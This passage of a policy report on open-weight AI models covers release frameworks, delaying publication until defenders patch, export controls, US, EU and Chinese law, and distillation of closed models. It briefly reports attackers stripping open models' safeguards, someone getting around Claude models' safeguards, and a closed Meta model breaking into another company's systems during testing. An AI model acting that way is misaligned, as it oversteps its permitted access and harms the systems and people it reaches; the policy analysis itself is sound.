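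They argue that an open-weight model should reach the stricter zones at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot filter requests or ban users. They also want developers to fine-tune a model for harm before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to judge the most dangerous version an attacker could make. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove safeguards, since a more expert group can do it once and share the result.

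One weakness of the framework is that it sets the amount of testing only by comparing a model with the closed frontier. Models above the frontier get the most intensive testing, those level with it get standard testing, and those well below it get lighter testing. But open models usually trail the frontier by several months, so even the most capable model that criminals can download could qualify for lighter testing. The baseline should also include the best model that attackers can already run without safeguards. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3 and deserved close scrutiny.

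Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example. But without a published worst-case study like OpenAI's, outsiders cannot judge whether the model met the framework's standard for the green zone. The order of the stages matters less than whether a bad result at one stage would have stopped the next.

Limiting downloads to verified users can help researchers study a model without giving it to everyone, but any recipient can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Approving fewer people makes a leak less likely, but it also sacrifices much of the benefit of open weights, which comes from having many users.

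### Waiting until defenders have patched

A developer that plans to publish weights can delay the release, give defenders early access, and publish once they have fixed the most serious flaws. This fits Brockman's idea of a window for defenders. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* likewise urges organisations to strengthen their systems within a limited time.

The first months of a delay probably help most. If defenders with early access fixed half of the remaining serious flaws each month, 71% of the flaws would remain after two weeks, the time Z.ai allowed. That would fall to 12.5% after three months and 1.6% after six. The real rate is unknown and varies between products.

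Delaying publication until a condition is met is therefore more useful than waiting a fixed number of weeks. The condition could be that maintainers have fixed a target share of known serious flaws and users have installed the fixes. A government testing institute would be better placed to judge whether it has been met than the developer, which has a commercial reason to publish. The condition would need to exempt equipment that no longer receives fixes, or the release might never happen.

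A delay harms honest users less if the developer sells access through an API in the meantime, but it still harms those who can't send their data to someone else. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 about a month after its release. If Z.ai had waited three months, the investigators would have needed an older open model or a closed provider willing to help.

A competitor can also end the delay by publishing first. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November, defenders would have gained two or three months. Waiting longer would have helped them little, and Z.ai would have lost customers to Moonshot AI. Companies therefore have more reason to accept a long delay if their competitors face the same condition. Amodei similarly thinks testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

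Delaying publication by a few months helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because biological defences take much longer to build. If a model gave a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to remove that ability before release, for example by filtering the training data, or keep the weights private until society had better defences.

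## What do governments allow, require and forbid?

A company has more reason to delay publishing weights if its competitors must also wait, and only governments can require that. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all still let developers publish the weights of capable models. EU law requires safety testing of the most powerful models, and China regulates the services that companies offer to its own public. The US government has focused on who may use which country's models.

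The law on copying closed models is patchy. Stealing a model's weights is a crime, but training another model on its answers usually breaches only a contract.

### American policy up to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), responded in July 2024. It examined the risks that open models add to those of closed models and older tools such as search engines, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and consider restrictions if those signs appeared.

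CAISI now collects much of this evidence by testing open models as they come out. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 measure what the models can do but don't set a capability level at which the government would step in.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department made the first American attempt to control model weights directly. Its export rule covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it had a broad exclusion for published weights. The rule applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed more closed models from control.

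The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Officials objected to the burden on American firms and the limits on chip sales to friendly countries, but not to the exemption for open weights. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for active support of open models, partly because a model that people around the world build on gives its home country influence. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

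California came closer to restricting publication. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from some versions fine-tuned by others. Opponents argued that nobody could safely publish weights under such a duty, and the governor vetoed the bill. A milder 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans whether or not they release weights.

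### Why export law struggles with published weights

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). They require a seller to get a licence before a particular transfer. American export regulations generally don't cover technology that is already public, including files that anyone can download without restriction. A company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one customer in Shanghai, but not to post the same file publicly.

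This exemption has a practical basis, since the government can't tell who has a file once it is public, and a licensing rule would mostly restrict the people who obey it. A Just Security article opposing blanket bans on software exports adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

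Congress could change the exemption. In 2024 a bill that would have made it easier for the president to limit exports of AI models won overwhelming bipartisan support in a House committee, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs*, but it did not become law. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a First Amendment question. In the 1990s, programmers who wanted to publish encryption software argued that computer code was protected speech, and some courts agreed. That argument is harder to make for weights, because people don't write them and don't read them to learn anything. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway.

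In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". One is before publication, when the developer holds the only copy. The American government has power over Meta at that point, for example, but not over Z.ai.

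Governments can also restrict access to computing power. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Without such rules, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. The rules may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

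The US government could also pressure the companies that store and run open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw any that fail a safety assessment. He argues that such a ban would stop more than just honest users, contrary to a common objection, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both.

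MacCarthy is probably right about casual users, because few people own a server that can run a model of this size. A ban would also deter ordinary companies. But it wouldn't remove copies already on private machines, and a criminal could rent a server abroad. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

### The order on Anthropic's strongest models

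Export law has more power over a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans.

According to *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026), the government acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted officials. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council describes the controls as "unprecedented".

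American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is less clear whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export, since the customer receives answers but not the weights. If it does, the government can cut off foreign access to any closed American model, while open models remain protected by the exemption for published technology. The law would then be stricter for closed models, even though their providers can already monitor and ban users.

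Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes Silicon Valley figures praising the Chinese model while the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's. A security researcher told Axios that limits on the best American models could make it harder for defenders to anticipate new threats as Chinese models improved.

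A Lawfare column calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by keeping its best models from rivals. The arrival of GLM-5.2 supports this only in part, because the model was much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, the predecessor of one of the blocked models. So the order kept the strongest hacking abilities from foreign users for a while. But they could still use a capable agent, and the order gave them a reason to choose one that no American official could switch off. Anthropic's models later became available again, and by September the company was selling their successors.

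### Chinese open models in America

The administration threatened action against Chinese developers in July, after accusing Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", quoted in Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. By mid-October the government had not added anyone to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

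Z.ai's case suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List would change little for open models. The company, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 and has published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since then. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Financial sanctions would go further by barring Americans from doing business with a developer. But they might not stop downloads either, because a free download involves no payment and American sanctions law exempts many "informational materials", which might include weights.

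Uren thinks an outright ban on foreign open models makes no sense, because Hugging Face and other American companies have good reasons to use them. Congress has mostly considered narrower measures. On 1 October, a Democratic and a Republican representative introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670). The bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and software built on them, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. An American company whose product ran on Qwen could lose its government customers.

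Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and extends to models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Without that extension, a supplier could evade the ban by renaming a Chinese model. But researchers can't yet reliably trace which model another was derived from, so the department would often have to trust the supplier. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only a committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

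On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare these models to Huawei network equipment, which became so common that Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. They consider the models harder to remove because other companies can adapt and rename them without disclosing their origin.

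*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, creating an AI "bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and supporting American open-weight models. The committees' chairmen asked for American developers of open-weight models to get access to federal computing power, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

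The administration has considered an even milder measure, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which reproduces another Reuters report. The plan would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. It would discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

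These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and limit the damage if a model contains a hidden fault, but they would do much less against criminals and spies. The House committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. American rules on procurement or disclosure would not have affected that attacker.

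A safety review could address misuse more directly, but the federal government's voluntary programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy notes that a closed Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. He sees no reason to review the first model and skip the second. A review could meet the usual objection, that anyone can remove the safeguards it approves, by testing the model without them before the developer publishes the weights. The objection is a good argument against testing only the model's refusals.

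The government has not published the framework for its reviews. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, among other things.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives open models lighter duties but does not exempt the most powerful ones. To qualify for the lighter duties, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research use or require a separate agreement from very large users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because it requires a security review for the largest hosting companies.

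| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
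| Test for serious dangers and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token of text, so the first stage of GLM-5's training took about

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about two-thirds of the threshold. Post-training also counts, so GLM-5.3, which builds on the same line of models, could be above or below it. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at hacking in September 2026, might therefore have escaped the automatic presumption.

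A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed for the same result halves every eight months, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ two years later and fall below the limit. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold, or by designating a particular model because of its abilities or number of users.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order would be effective against a closed model, but for an open one it would reach only the websites that host the files.

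Unlike American federal law, the Act requires developers of the most powerful open models to look for dangers and reduce them. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to publish, so a company that tests badly, or not at all, may be fined after the weights have spread. Fines would also be harder to collect from a company with no business in Europe. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current rules were not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw after release. The new powers only partly address that criticism.

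### China

Chinese policy encourages the release of open models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines for spreading AI through the economy. In them, the council promises to support open-source communities, encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits, and calls for open-source projects and tools with international influence.

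The House committees quote that last phrase as evidence of a strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They also quote researchers at a state academy, who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This supports the committees' reading more clearly than the guidelines do, but the researchers don't make policy. The State Council's goal of international influence resembles that of the American AI Action Plan, under which the United States also wants the world to build on its models. The committees add that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

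China regulates public AI services more strictly than the publication of model weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The rules exclude organisations that develop models without offering a service to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore publish weights for foreigners without going through this process, but a company that builds a Chinese chatbot on those weights must go through it.

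Beijing may become more cautious about open-weight models. In July Uren described early reports that it was considering export controls on new ones, and he thought it was unlikely to stay comfortable with companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. China already has a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and in 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so Beijing had not imposed a general ban by then.

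If China does restrict exports, its controls could work better than American ones, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. The Chinese government can block the release of these companies' models before anyone else has a copy, while the US government can do this only with American developers.

### Copying a closed model

Contract law is the simplest protection for a closed model. A customer who uses its answers to train a competing model, against the provider's terms, has broken a contract, and the provider can close the account and sue. But suing is difficult when the customer used a false name and is based in China, and the contract does not bind someone who finds the answers online.

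Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit this description well, and someone who stole them could go to prison. The model's answers are a poor fit because the provider shows them to every customer. American law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained legally. But it forbids getting the secret by deception, so the alleged use of thousands of fraudulent accounts could matter in court.

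A 2020 federal appeals court ruling about insurance quotes may help providers. A competitor had used a program to copy millions of quotes from a website where anyone could look up a few. The court held that this could amount to stealing a trade secret, even though no single quote was secret. A provider could argue that millions of its model's answers together reveal how the model works. It would still have to show that the answers contained a secret and that the new model had used it.

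Copyright gives developers less protection, because American law covers only work with a human author and an automatic process produces the weights. Developers might argue that their choice of data and settings makes them authors, but the law is unsettled. A model's answers also lack a clear human author, and OpenAI's terms assign any rights in them to the customer. If nobody owns a copyright in an open model's weights, its developer can enforce the licence only as a contract with people who accepted it.

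These laws were not written with distillation in mind, so the White House and Congress have looked for other tools. The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, described the problem, but the president cannot impose penalties without a law that authorizes them. Six months later, CTB with Zhou Zhou found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation.

The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. According to Just Security, the bill would require assessments of attempts to extract models, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. As introduced, *H.R. 8283* (2026) covers "closed-source, American-owned" models, so a company that learned from an open model such as gpt-oss would not fall under it.

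FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get around limits on chips by distilling American models instead of training its own. That overstates what distillation can do, since a developer still needs chips to train and run the new model. The bill's penalties are not entirely new, since Bessent had already put sanctions and the Entity List "on the table" without it. Its main additions would be a regular process and a public list, which could warn cloud companies and investors about a developer. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the costs of bills for Congress, expected the bill's restrictions to affect few people or companies.

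Providers have also tried to make copying harder. In October Anthropic reported that, with new defences in place, distillers could extract 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. David Sacks, a prominent adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. The defences work against users in any country, though Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected providers.

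H.R. 8283 still needs the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's vote on 22 April as the last action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
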